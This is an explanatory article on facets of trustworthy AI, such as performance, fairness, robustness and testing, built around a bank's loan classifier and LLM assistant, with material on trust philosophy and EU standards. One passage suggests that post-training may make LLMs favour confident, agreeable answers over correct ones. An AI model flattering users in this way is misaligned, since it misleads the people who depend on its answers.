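# Facets of trust in AI systems: performance, adversarial robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability, uncertainty, data quality and testing

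## What it means to trust an AI system

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for research into the properties an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs before people have good reason to depend on it, and into ways of measuring those properties. Computer scientists do most of the technical work, while philosophers and psychologists argue over what "trust" should mean in the first place. Little of this research treats trust as one quantity. Researchers usually study a single property, such as accuracy, fairness between groups of people or the protection of personal data, with definitions and tests that belong to that property alone. Each separately defined and measured property is a *facet* of trustworthiness. (Other writers say aspect, dimension, pillar or requirement.)

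### Two systems in one bank

A bank might run two AI systems. One is a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. The bank uses it to sort people into those likely to repay a loan and those likely to default. The other is an assistant that answers customers' written questions about loans. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large collections of text to produce text.

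To build the classifier, developers collect records of past loans. Each record holds facts known at the time of the application, such as income and existing debts, and a label for whether the borrower later defaulted. The model is essentially a formula that turns these facts into a score using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training typically compares the scores with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developers then choose a threshold, and the classifier flags every new applicant who scores above it. The rule for who is a bad risk comes from the data rather than being written by a person. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, think this may make unanticipated behaviour more likely than in other software. The term *classical model* covers any model trained for one prediction task with a fixed set of outputs, including deep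 neural networks used that way.

The bank's classifier is tested on 10,000 past applicants and flags 1,200 as likely defaulters. Of those, 600 defaulted and 600 repaid. Another 400 applicants defaulted without being flagged. A and B stand for any two groups whose unequal treatment would matter.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Defaulted | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
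| Defaulted and flagged | 384 | 216 | 600 |

Developers of an LLM gather web pages, books and program code, cut them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. A model trained only this way continues whatever text it receives, and may well follow a customer's question with three more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the LLM's parameters are adjusted to favour answers that the second model scores highly. In use, the model receives the bank's instructions along with the customer's question and produces a reply one token at a time,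 usually with some randomness, so the same question can get two different replies.

The assistant differs from the classifier in three ways. First, its output is open-ended. The classifier can make only two kinds of error, flagging someone who would repay or missing someone who would default, but a single reply from the assistant can be right about the interest rate, wrong about the early repayment fee and rude to the customer. Second, the assistant has no single task, since customers ask it to explain a clause, compare two loans or draft a complaint. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) that people use LLMs so far beyond the purpose of their training that traditional notions of reliability break down. Third, the training data are too large to inspect. An analyst could read 10,000 loan records, but nobody can read the trillions of tokens used to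 train a current LLM, and a bank that buys its model from a supplier may never see them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A loan officer who rejects an application because a classifier flagged it is relying on the classifier. Trust is an attitude, which may or may not be why she acted on the flag. Trustworthiness is a property that the classifier has or lacks regardless of what she thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction between attitude and property.

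To trust another party is to be willing to be vulnerable to it because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes this definition, which psychologists often use and which comes from Mayer and co-authors (1995). Applied to AI, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system that could harm them if it fails. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting the system for a stated purpose. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI and found that authors repeatedly use the two terms interchangeably, as if people would automatically trust a well-built system the right amount.

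Reliance needs to be measured separately from trust because many other things affect it. The loan officer may follow the flags because she thinks well of the classifier, or because she has forty files to clear by five o'clock. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives that weaken the link between trust and reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were in roughly that position. They said AI was weak at mathematics and prone to inventing facts, but used it heavily anyway; one explained that at two in the morning it was the only option. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. Interviews like these show that trust and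 reliance can diverge, but not how often they do.

Researchers who ignore this distinction can mismeasure trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that measure trust in programming assistants by the share of suggestions programmers accept. Some of these studies were co-written by employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption. Many programmers use these tools even though they distrust their accuracy. A bank would make the same mistake if it inferred customers' trust from how often they use its assistant.

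### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers hold that the loan officer cannot trust the classifier at all, however good it is. This view goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trust depends on the other person's good will towards you, whereas reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. This explains why broken trust feels like betrayal. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one morning they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) gives the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday without trusting her to.

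If trust requires good will, which machines lack, then talk of trusting AI is a category mistake, because it applies the concept to the wrong kind of thing. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, examines three accounts of trust. All three require confidence, belief in the other party's competence, and vulnerability, and Ryan accepts that people can meet these conditions with AI. The affective account also requires that our dependence move the other party to act well, which is impossible for a system without feelings. The normative account requires a party we can properly blame, which also rules out AI. The rational account, which treats trust as a prediction of performance, can apply to AI, but Ryan denies that such a prediction is trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and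 rely on it, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy.

Ryan's worry is partly moral. If we say the AI broke our trust, the company that built it can avoid responsibility. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 commentary excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Hatherley proposes speaking of reliable AI and keeping "trust" for relations between agents.

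The premise about good will is open to dispute. People seem to trust strangers without assuming much good will. Relying on someone's good will is also not enough for trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, because a confidence trickster relies on yours without trusting you. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, add that we ordinarily say we trust our own well-kept car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, and that anyone who thinks this impossible must explain why we talk that way. They also explain betrayal differently. If a colleague always brings spare sandwiches, you may predict that there will be some, but you have no right to them and no reason to feel betrayed when there are none. On their view, trust differs from reliance because it involves expecting that something *ought* to happen, and they think an AI's function can ground that expectation without any good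 will. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, places the burden of proof on Ryan, who applies standards from human relationships to machines without showing that they are appropriate there.

Another reply is that the trust is placed in the people behind an AI system, not in the system itself. Someone who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts the people who built and maintain it, an example that Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, takes from the literature on this view. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, extend the idea to a network of technology, developers, professional users and legal institutions, in which the technology need only be reliable while the human parts can be trustworthy in the full sense. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can treat a group unjustly even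 when everyone in it means well. The debate remains unresolved. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) counts trusting someone as one way of treating them as a person, but takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person.

Speaking only of reliance on AI, and not of trust, is coherent, and the concern about responsibility behind this view is a good one. Kelp and Simion make the practical objection that people may refuse to rely on a useful system they do not trust, but this looks weaker given that the students did rely on such a system at two in the morning. Still, the choice of word matters less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Ryan's criticism does not undermine the ideas of confidence, competence and vulnerability, and a bank needs evidence about what its systems can do whether it calls them trustworthy or reliable.

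### Trust that a contract will hold

The relevant kind of evidence depends on what people expect of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the account of trust that much later work on AI builds on. It keeps the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems and can feel betrayed by them, but its definition does not require the system to have good will.

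Trust requires vulnerability, which means the person believes a bad outcome for her is possible but not certain. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where the loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. An experiment that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task, with nothing at stake, therefore does not measure trust.

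The account also holds that trust in AI is always trust in a *contract*, meaning any behaviour, stated or implied, that the system is supposed to maintain. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it, and a person trusts the model to that contract if she believes it has this capability and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Even the contract "the model is correct" involves more than overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, and a user learns from an explanation that it does better on some kinds of applicant than on others. The model's overall accuracy is the same, but she has more reason to trust it on particular cases because she can tell where it is likely to be right.

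People often trust systems for bad reasons, so Jacovi and colleagues separate warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness produced it. An experimenter can test this by measuring users' trust, secretly making the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and measuring again. If customers trust the bank's assistant because its replies are fluent and the app looks expensive, their trust won't change when the assistant is given last year's interest rates. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even when the rates were correct. The same test applies to distrust, which is useful when it reflects a real weakness.

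However, Ferrario and Loi observe in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not determine how much trust is right. A customer's confidence might rise and fall with the assistant's accuracy and still be far too high at every point.

Warranted trust can come from two sources, the system's reasoning and its observed behaviour. Trust is *intrinsic* when the user understands how the system actually reaches its outputs and that process matches her idea of how such a decision should be made. A layperson may be able to follow every step of a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) for an expert task but gain no intrinsic trust, because she does not know what good reasoning about the subject looks like. Whether explanations raise trust in practice is a separate, empirical question. Trust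 is *extrinsic* when it comes from observed behaviour, through an expert's verdict, records of the system in real use, or a test set of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues treat extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation. The labels must be correct, the test cases must resemble future ones, and a good score must mean that the system can keep the contract in question.

The bank's loan officer might have both intrinsic and extrinsic trust in the classifier, if its formula is simple enough to read and the 10,000 records resemble next year's applicants. Her trust in the assistant is mostly extrinsic because she can't understand its billions of parameters. Even that trust is limited, since a test of 500 questions covers only a small part of what customers will type.

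Someone may trust a system to keep one contract but not another, because evidence for one may be no evidence for the other. The classifier caught 600 of 1,000 defaulters, which is relevant to a contract to find defaulters but not to whether an outsider could recover someone's loan record from the model, or whether the scores will hold up in a recession. Equal results on test sets for groups A and B would support a contract not to discriminate, but only in the sense of fairness that the test measures. Jacovi and colleagues note that the formal measures of fairness capture different things and that no system can satisfy them all. They read the European guidelines' requirements as a list of possible contracts, each with its own documents and methods of analysis. Evidence also goes out of date. Ferrario treats trustworthiness as relative to time as well as context, since the data a system processes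 after release drift away from the data its designers tested it on.

A contract also has beneficiaries, who may not include the person exposed to the harm. Paaßen and colleagues describe a system that estimates people's risk of illness and has passed every certification. If a health insurer uses it to set premiums, a customer still has reason to distrust it, because the insurer earns more when the estimates are high. Similarly, a contract to find defaulters protects the bank's money. The loan applicant could see that the classifier fulfils this contract and still want to know about the 600 people it flagged who repaid their loans.

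## How the literature divides trustworthiness into facets

If trust in AI is always trust in some contract, as Jacovi and colleagues hold, somebody has to choose which contracts matter. Governments, companies and academics have all drawn up lists. These lists overlap a good deal, but the boundaries between their categories differ, and the same word sometimes means different things in different lists.

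### Seven lists

The best-known European list comes from the expert group behind the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) gives its seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and good data handling; transparency; fairness and non-discrimination; benefit to society and the environment; and accountability. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. NIST is currently revising the framework.

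IBM divides trustworthiness into five "pillars": explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. In his book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), IBM researcher Kush Varshney starts instead from research on trust between people, which suggests that we look for competence, reliability, openness and concern for our interests. He turns these into four attributes of a machine-learning system: basic performance, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose.

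Two academic surveys share the main title *Trustworthy AI*. Liu and colleagues (2022) cover safety and robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and environmental well-being. Li and colleagues (2023) leave out environmental well-being and add generalisation (how well a model does on cases it has not seen), transparency and reproducibility. *TrustLLM* (2024), a set of tests for LLMs, has eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability.

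The table compares these lists with the eight facets examined here. "Own" means the facet has its own heading in the list, "in" means a broader heading covers it, and a dash means no heading covers it.

| Facet | EU group | NIST | IBM | Varshney | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | in technical robustness | own | – | own | – | in generalisation | in truthfulness |
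| Adversarial robustness | in technical robustness | in security | in robustness | in reliability | in robustness | in robustness | in safety and robustness |
| Fairness | own | own | own | in reliability | own | own | own |
| Privacy | own, with data governance | own | own | – | own | own | own |
| Explainability | in transparency | own | own | in human interaction | own | own | in transparency |
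| Uncertainty | in technical robustness | – | – | in human interaction | – | – | – |
| Data quality | own, with privacy | in several | – | – | – | – | – |
| Testing | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Fairness and privacy appear most consistently across the lists. Varshney does not include privacy among his attributes, but his book has a chapter on it under data. Performance is missing from two lists, perhaps because their writers assumed that nobody would deploy a model that does not work. Among the properties of a model, uncertainty gets the least attention. The EU guidelines ask that a system indicate how likely errors are when it cannot avoid them, but they put this under accuracy, where it is easy to overlook.

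"Robustness" is the word most likely to mislead. NIST uses it to mean a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, treats "generalizability" as a synonym, and covers deliberate attacks under security. Liu and colleagues use it mainly to mean resistance to attack. The bank's classifier might keep performing well in a recession, yet an applicant who knows which figures to adjust on the form might still fool it easily. Two suppliers could therefore disagree about whether it is robust and both be truthful, because they are using different definitions.

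Most of the lists also include items outside the eight facets, such as accountability, human oversight and environmental well-being. These depend largely on what organisations do with a system. For example, the bank's 10,000 test cases cannot show whether a rejected applicant can appeal to a human, which may matter more to her than the classifier's accuracy.

### Which properties rest on which

Most lists put their facets side by side, but NIST draws "valid and reliable" as a base beneath the other characteristics, because it regards validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

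These come first because fairness, privacy and explainability are worth very little in a system that does its job badly. Suppose the bank replaced its classifier with a program that flags 12% of applicants at random, the same share as now. The program would flag groups A and B at about the same rate. It could not leak anyone's loan record, because it would use none, and it would be easy to explain. But it would catch only about 120 of the 1,000 defaulters, while the classifier catches 600.

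NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box running alongside all the other characteristics. Accountability requires transparency, because nobody can answer for a decision if nobody can find out how the system made it. Without transparency, outsiders also have trouble telling whether a system is accurate, secure or fair, though NIST points out that transparency does not make it so.

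NIST does not specify how much of each characteristic is enough, leaving the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but it also advises organisations to balance the characteristics against one another and accepts that they rarely all apply. If the weakest characteristic sets the limit, strong privacy cannot make up for poor fairness, but balancing seems to allow this.

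### Behaviour, ingredients and evidence

The eight facets also differ in kind, which a flat list doesn't show. Performance, adversarial robustness, fairness and uncertainty describe how a model behaves, so an examiner can measure them by giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. For fairness, she sorts the outputs by group; for adversarial robustness, she deliberately alters the inputs; and for uncertainty, she compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

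Privacy and explainability fit this description less neatly. Someone can exploit the model's behaviour by using the classifier's scores to work out whether a neighbour's loan was among the training records. Some privacy guarantees, however, concern the training procedure and hold no matter what queries the finished model receives. Explainability depends on the audience as well as the model. Still, like the other four, both are properties a system can have more or less of.

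Data quality is a property of the data that developers use to build a model. Imagine that a clerk at the bank wrongly recorded some late payers as defaulters. The error exists before the model does, and training on those records teaches the classifier to flag people who would merely have paid late. If the same clerk labelled the test cases, the classifier scores well for repeating the clerk's mistake, so the test hides the damage. NIST's definition of accuracy allows for this because it counts closeness either to true values or to values that people accept as true.

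None of the seven lists includes testing, even though TrustLLM consists of tests, probably because testing is an activity and not, strictly speaking, a part of trustworthiness. An untested classifier may be as accurate as a thoroughly tested one, but the bank has no good reason to believe that it is. Further tests would tell the bank more about the classifier but would improve it only if someone acted on the results. The EU group and Liu and colleagues come closest to including testing by asking that systems be open to audit, but this only requires that evidence be obtainable. Testing is still worth studying alongside the other facets because every figure for them comes from a test and can be no more reliable than that test.

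Technical standards seem to divide trustworthiness in a similar way. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official portal for standards, lists separate international standards for data quality, for measuring the performance of classifiers and for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A further series on testing AI is still in development.

### How European standard-writers have divided the ground

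In Europe these divisions have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include credit assessment, so the Act affects the bank's classifier. Among other things, high-risk systems must keep logs, be transparent to the organisations using them, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that a system conforming to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, which is an incentive to follow the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference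 to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a series called prEN 18229, *AI trustworthiness framework*. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) Its divisions have moved repeatedly. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité has two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute registered a third part, on transparency and human oversight together, under the title ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July Portail Qualité had logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3, with accuracy and robustness gone from the series. They came back on 4 August, when work began on DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* Part 4, on accuracy, and on a separate DIN project for Part 5, on robustness. (DIN is the German standards body.)

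The catalogues are not fully up to date. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", though the abstract there is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry has the new title. DIN's abstract for Part 1, "Logging", describes a general framework for trustworthiness and a method for adapting it to particular sectors. A single document on trustworthiness seems to have gradually become five documents on narrower subjects.

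The five subjects follow the Act's wording more closely than they follow any theory of trust. Bias, dataset quality and cybersecurity have separate draft standards outside the series, and the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. A supplier who wants to show that its classifier resists manipulation will therefore probably need a different document from the one titled "Robustness". Separating accuracy from robustness is reasonable, though, since NIST notes that the two can be in tension.

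None of the five parts is finished. Part 1 went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* page forecasts publication in May 2027. German consultation on Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. DIN dates its edition of the Part 2 draft January 2027. Work on Parts 4 and 5 is just starting. The European Parliament reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one. As of October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on how providers manage quality.

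The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of these delays. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Part 1 took almost 26 months from the start of the project to formal comment. At that pace, the standards on accuracy and robustness would reach the same stage in about September 2028, nine months after the bank's duties begin. The drafters may well be quicker, since they presumably have text from the old joint part. For general-purpose models, such as the LLM behind the bank's assistant, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

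### Whether a list can justify its own contents

Simion and Kelp think that lists of this kind are the wrong place to start. Even if an AI system were trustworthy exactly when it had every property on some list, we would still not know why those properties mattered, or why, for example, explainability belonged on the list and transparency did not. Without that explanation, the list may only describe familiar examples of trustworthy AI, and so may fail on unfamiliar ones. Lists written before 2022 faced roughly this problem when LLM assistants came into wide use.

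Simion and Kelp also object that the listed properties may amount only to reliability. If trust is more than reliance, trustworthiness must be more than reliability, and it is unclear whether adding more properties to the list would capture what is missing.

The first objection is a little unfair to some of the lists. The EU group derived its requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Varshney justifies each of his attributes by saying that people look for its counterpart in one another. But the four principles are themselves a list, so Simion and Kelp's question about the seven requirements applies to them too. Varshney's analogy with people is open to the complaint that Simion and Kelp make about accounts of trustworthiness based on good will or virtue, which is that they are too anthropocentric.

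They also consider a less demanding theory, Katherine Hawley's, on which being trustworthy means avoiding commitments you will not fulfil. An AI system cannot literally make commitments, but perhaps its design commits it to certain things. Their counterexample is a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design calls for, so under this theory it is as trustworthy as a system that finds them. The theory also seems to count a system as trustworthy if it does nothing. A self-driving car that never agrees to take you anywhere breaks no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

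The tumour example also matters for regulation, because the AI Act defines performance as a system's "ability to achieve its intended purpose" (as quoted in the draft of Part 1 that iTeh Standards reproduces). The provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that described the purpose narrowly enough could therefore report excellent performance for a system that misses simple tumours.

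Simion and Kelp argue that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations its function creates. To call it trustworthy outright is to say that it comes close enough to meeting all the obligations that matter in the context. A system's *design function* is what its makers intended, while its *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Artefacts can acquire functions in the same way. Cancer-detection systems exist today partly because earlier ones found tumours, so one that cannot find them is malfunctioning, even if it follows its design faithfully. When the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

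On this account a property belongs on the list for a given type of system if that type needs it to meet its obligations, and different systems get different lists. Credit-scoring systems should be explainable, Simion and Kelp suggest, because people need to know why a lender rejected their mortgage application if they are to improve their chances next time. They think a diagnostic system may not owe patients an explanation, since most patients could not follow one. (A doctor who has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis might disagree.)

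For the bank's classifier, performance is easy to derive from the theory. Lenders keep using classifiers because they separate people who repay from people who default, so the classifier ought to perform well and keep doing so as conditions change. Fairness and explainability are harder to derive. If lenders adopted credit scoring because it saved them money, its success consists of benefits to lenders, and explaining rejections to applicants may have played no part in it. A scoring system could even have survived partly because treating one group unfairly was profitable. Simion and Kelp could reply that systems which flout the law or outrage the public do not last, so fairness helps explain why other systems survive. That may be true, but then the list of facets depends on law and public opinion, and the theory provides no grounds for objecting to unfairness that they tolerate.

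It is hard to say what an LLM's function is. The developer built the model for almost any task involving text, the bank wants it to answer questions about loans, and a customer wants help drafting a complaint against the bank. The model's history does not settle the matter. Post-training adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, and developers keep the models that users like, which is quite close to a history of success and positive feedback. But people sometimes prefer a confident, agreeable answer to a correct one. If these models persist because they please people, pleasing people might count as their etiological function, which would then override a design that aimed at accuracy. Simion and Kelp can answer that only effects that truly benefit users create a function, but they would then need an independent account of what benefits users, which is much of what the lists were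 trying to provide.

A better approach is to judge trustworthiness for a particular job, as Simion and Kelp's treatment of people already suggests. Being a trustworthy babysitter is different from being trustworthy in general, and the job determines which obligations count. The bank can likewise ask whether its assistant is trustworthy *as a source of information about its loans*. Quoting the right early repayment fee is then very important, and skill at writing poetry is irrelevant. The drawback is that we can infer little from the answer about the same LLM in a hospital. Whoever deploys the model can use a general list such as TrustLLM's to find properties to check in either place, but still has to work out which ones the job requires.

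## Performance and testing

At a minimum, the bank needs its classifier to tell people who will default from people who will repay. The test sorts 10,000 past applicants into four groups.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8,400 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a model's output matches the true outcome. The classifier was right about 600 defaulters and 8,400 people who repaid, so its accuracy is 90%. When one outcome is rare, even a useless model can be highly accurate. For example, a rule that approves everyone would also be 90% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,000 people who repaid.

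Other measures distinguish the classifier from the approve-everyone rule. *Precision* is the share of flagged applicants who defaulted, here 600 of 1,200, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of defaulters that the classifier flagged, 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The approve-everyone rule has a recall of zero. The *false-positive rate* is the share of repayers that the classifier flagged, 600 of 9,000, or about 6.7%. Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the same 600 wrongly flagged people, but a supplier would probably quote the false-positive rate, because "one good customer in fifteen" sounds much better than "half of all flags are wrong".

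The tie at 90% arises because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. Compared with approving everyone, the classifier catches 600 defaulters but wrongly flags 600 good customers, so the two cancel out. If a missed default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, the classifier's errors cost 400 × 5 + 600 = 2,600 units, while approving everyone costs 5,000.

Moving the threshold changes all these figures. Suppose the bank flagged only the 400 highest scorers and 280 of them defaulted. Precision would rise to 70% and accuracy to 91.6%, but recall would fall to 28% because the classifier would miss 720 defaulters instead of 400.

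### Held-out tests and distribution shift

These figures indicate how well the classifier will perform on new cases only if none of the 10,000 test cases were used in training. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training records, including their random noise, and then do badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and use this *held-out test set* only at the end. If they used it to choose among fifty versions of the model, the best score would be partly due to luck on those cases, so they usually choose using a separate validation set.

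If future applicants come from the same population as the held-out test cases, accuracy on them should be close to 90%. This prediction fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The mix of applicants may change, for example because the bank starts lending to students. Default may become more common among all kinds of applicants. Or the same facts about an applicant may come to predict a different outcome, as when interest rates rise and people can no longer manage debts they could before.

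Even a simple shift in the data can make a metric misleading. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate to 20% without changing recall or the false-positive rate. Among 10,000 new applicants, the classifier flags 1,200 of the 2,000 defaulters and about 533 of the 8,000 others. Accuracy drops to about 87% but precision rises to 69%, so a manager who watched only precision would think the classifier had improved. A real recession would probably change recall and the false-positive rate too, and we cannot tell from the old test by how much.

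Developers can test how a model handles change over time by training it on older loans and testing it on newer ones. A random split hides the effect of such change because the training and test data come from the same years. Splitting by date helps reveal the effect of gradual change, but the newest records may still not include a sudden change such as a recession.

### When nobody knows the right answer

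Accuracy, precision and recall all require the true outcome, which is often unavailable. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. All 10,000 of the bank's test applicants must have received loans, since otherwise the bank could not know whether they repaid. Once the bank starts refusing the people its classifier flags, it no longer learns which of them would have repaid, so it cannot count false positives. It could approve a small random sample of flagged applicants to find out, but this would lead to some extra defaults. Even for approved loans, it may wait years for the outcome.

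*Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids the need for an oracle by checking whether outputs change as expected when inputs change. A tester may not know the sine of 29 degrees, but she knows it equals the sine of 151 degrees. If a program gives different values for the two, it contains a bug, even if she can't tell which value is wrong.

For the classifier, the tester might take a real application and raise only the income. The default score should not go up. Changing the applicant's reference number should not affect the score, and neither should converting every amount from pounds to pence, provided the software knows the unit. She can run thousands of these checks without knowing whether any applicant repaid.

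A model can pass these checks while being wrong in a consistent way. For example, a classifier that gave every applicant the same score would pass all three. People also choose the expected relations, and they may be mistaken. An implausibly high stated income might be a sign of fraud, which would make a higher score reasonable.

### Testing subgroups, data and the surrounding system

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still work badly for one group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the classifier is right about only 300 of them. If it is right about 8,700 of the other 9,500, its accuracy is 90% overall but only 60% for the self-employed. Testers therefore calculate the measures separately for subgroups that matter. They should be careful about testing many subgroups, because at the usual 5% significance level they should expect about one in twenty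 to look unusual by chance.

The data need tests too, because the classifier's rule comes from them. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may also change its behaviour as it learns from new data. They recommend checking that every field has the expected format, type and range. Data errors that don't crash the program are more dangerous than those that do, because they may go unnoticed. For example, if a branch office enters monthly income where the classifier requires annual income, the classifier will still produce a score.

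Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google turned this sort of advice into a checklist, *The ML Test Score* (2017). It has 28 checks, seven in each of four areas:

- **Data:** for example, whether each input is worth including and whether the code that prepares it has been tested.
- **Model:** whether a simpler model would do as well, how quickly the model goes stale, and whether quality is sufficient on important subgroups.
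- **Infrastructure:** whether the team can reproduce the training and quickly return to an earlier version.
- **Monitoring:** whether someone finds out when incoming data change, when the live system computes inputs differently from the training system, or when predictions get worse.

A team earns half a point for running a check by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the *lowest* of the four area totals, so a bank with 5 points each for data, model and infrastructure but half a point for monitoring scores 0.5. This rule is severe but sensible, since good tests before release do little for a classifier that nobody monitors during a recession. But the score measures how thoroughly a team tests rather than how well the model performs, so a carefully monitored classifier can still have 50% precision.

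Researchers test AI systems for more than performance. *Machine Learning Testing* (2020), a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, sorts the properties tested into correctness, overfitting, robustness, security, efficiency, fairness, interpretability and privacy. Improving one property may worsen another, as when training a model to resist attacks lowers its accuracy. The survey also classifies faults by whether they occur in the data, the developers' code or the underlying software library. Faults in any of the three can cause bad predictions and produce the same low score.

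### What a benchmark measures

The bank's assistant does many tasks, so no single accuracy figure describes it. Developers of LLMs report scores on many *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to score. The tester can compare a reply with a reference answer, calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, run the code the model wrote, or ask another model to grade the reply. Comparison with a reference answer suits a question about the early repayment fee, but the bank would need a human or a model to judge a draft letter of complaint.

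The same model can score differently depending on which of these the tester uses, and on smaller choices such as the wording of the prompt and the amount of randomness in the replies. The news site The Decoder reports a comparison by the research group Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same set of hard science questions when only settings like these changed. That six-point difference is often larger than the gap between rival models.

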